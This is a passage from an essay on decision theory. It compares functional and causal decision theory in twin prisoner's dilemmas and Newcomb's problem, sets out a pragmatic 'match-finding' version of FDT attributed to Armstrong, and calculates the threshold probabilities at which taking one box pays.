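Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so the agent cooperates. The same argument applies to MacAskill's calculators, because the agent can still infer what a prediction is when it is written differently.

This answers the charge that only statistics could connect two programs. But step 2 works only if the program treats the colours alike. If it broke ties alphabetically, swapping "red" and "blue" could turn a legitimate step into a mistake. Also, most predictors and brothers are not translations of the agent, so no similar proof applies to them.

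The argument also still relies on the false supposition. If FDT cooperates, no legitimate record ends in "defect", so step 4 is about a record that doesn't exist. An agent who had already worked out FDT's output could suppose that the record ends in "defect" and use explosion to prove that her twin would cooperate. To avoid this, she has to stop after using the translation, just as an agent with a graph stops after following the arrows. Deciding which proofs may be used this way still requires judgement.

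### A match that the agent can find and use

Armstrong's pragmatic version of FDT, from 2026, doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. It counts a match between the agent's decision-making and some other process only if she can find it, check it and gain by acting on it. She decides in four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. Look for processes that seem to match her own under some translation of inputs and outputs.
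3. For each one, find the plan that would be best if the other process followed it. Allow for the probability that the match isn't real, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. Adopt the best such plan if it is worth more than the CDT act. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

A match doesn't have to be complete. If two negotiators respond alike to a low offer, that is enough for a decision about a low offer, even if they respond differently to everything else. To check a match, the agent can compare the programs, or try many inputs and look for one where the two processes disagree. She can also test a supposed predictor with randomised trials, for example by persuading a random half of a group to take one box. A predictor who reads genes would miss the change, while one who models people's reasoning after the persuasion would notice it.

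This gives sensible answers in most of the cases. The sign-flipping calculators match, because one simple rule translates between them. The agent cooperates with a copy. She takes one box when the predictor simulates her, but both if the predictor goes by a gene or a fixed nationality. She ignores the US economy, because nobody has found a match with it that she could use. She usually takes both boxes when the predictor is a perceptive human, who may not be able to tell someone who will take one box from someone who wants to seem that way. Armstrong accepts that the advice can switch more than once as the predictor improves. If the agent became clever enough to tell whether she was the simulation, her best plan would be to take one box in the simulation and both in real life.

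The drawback is that what an agent should do depends on which matches she can find. If her opponent is a disguised copy of her and she doesn't recognise it, she follows CDT and defects. On a dependency graph, her failure to recognise the copy would be a missing arrow, and so a mistake, but Armstrong regards it as an acceptable result of her limits. Two agents in the same situation can rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. An agent also has to judge how simple a translation must be and how much testing is enough.

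This version needs no general theory of counterpossibles, and its fixed procedure stops the agent's reasoning before it reaches a contradiction. But step 3 still requires her to calculate how much she would get from plans she won't adopt, assuming that the matching process would have followed those plans too. Her tests show that the two processes give the same answers to many different problems. She has to decide whether that agreement is a good reason to change both answers together in a problem where each process has only one possible answer.

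### How likely the prediction is to follow

If the agent is prepared to give a probability to the prediction's changing with her output, she may not need to know it very precisely. None of these writers gives the following calculation, which uses the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Let *r* be the probability that the prediction follows her output, whichever output she supposes. Otherwise, the prediction stays the same under both suppositions, and box B is full with some probability *q*. Her expected payoffs are:

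- for taking one box, *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- for taking both, (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with *q* cancel when we subtract the second from the first. Taking one box is better by *r* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever *r* is more than 0.001. The earlier figures of $990,000 and $11,000 correspond to *r* = 0.98, because the chance of a full box falls from 99% to 1% when she supposes the other output.

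The threshold is so low only because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. Bentham's Bulldog uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prize is $2,000 and the sure amount is still $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is then *r* × $2,000 − $1,000, and *r* has to be more than 0.5:

| *r* | Advantage of one box, $1,000,000 prize | Advantage of one box, $2,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
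| 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 | −$998 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 | −$800 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 | $0 |
| 0.98 | $979,000 | $960 |

Two people could disagree about whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.98 and both take one box with the larger prize, but they would choose differently with the smaller one. The formula for the larger prize also applies to the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where the payoffs have the same structure. A woman who thought there was only a 1% chance that her brother's choice would follow hers should therefore cooperate with him, and would expect to gain $9,000 by doing so.

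She can also be unsure what *r* is. If she gives 10% probability to an account on which *r* is 0.5 and 90% to one on which it is 0, the average is 0.05, so she takes one box for an expected gain of $49,000.

None of this answers Bentham's Bulldog, who claims that *r* has no value, not that it is small or hard to discover. The agent can average several accounts of *r* only if one of them could be correct. Her choice of ordering wouldn't matter if every reasonable ordering of impossible worlds put *r* above 0.001, but an ordering that keeps the past fixed makes *r* exactly 0, and a follower of CDT thinks that ordering is the most reasonable. Armstrong's rule does supply a number, the probability that a tested match is real. A critic can accept that number and still ask why a match that has held for every output the function gives should also hold for one it never gives.
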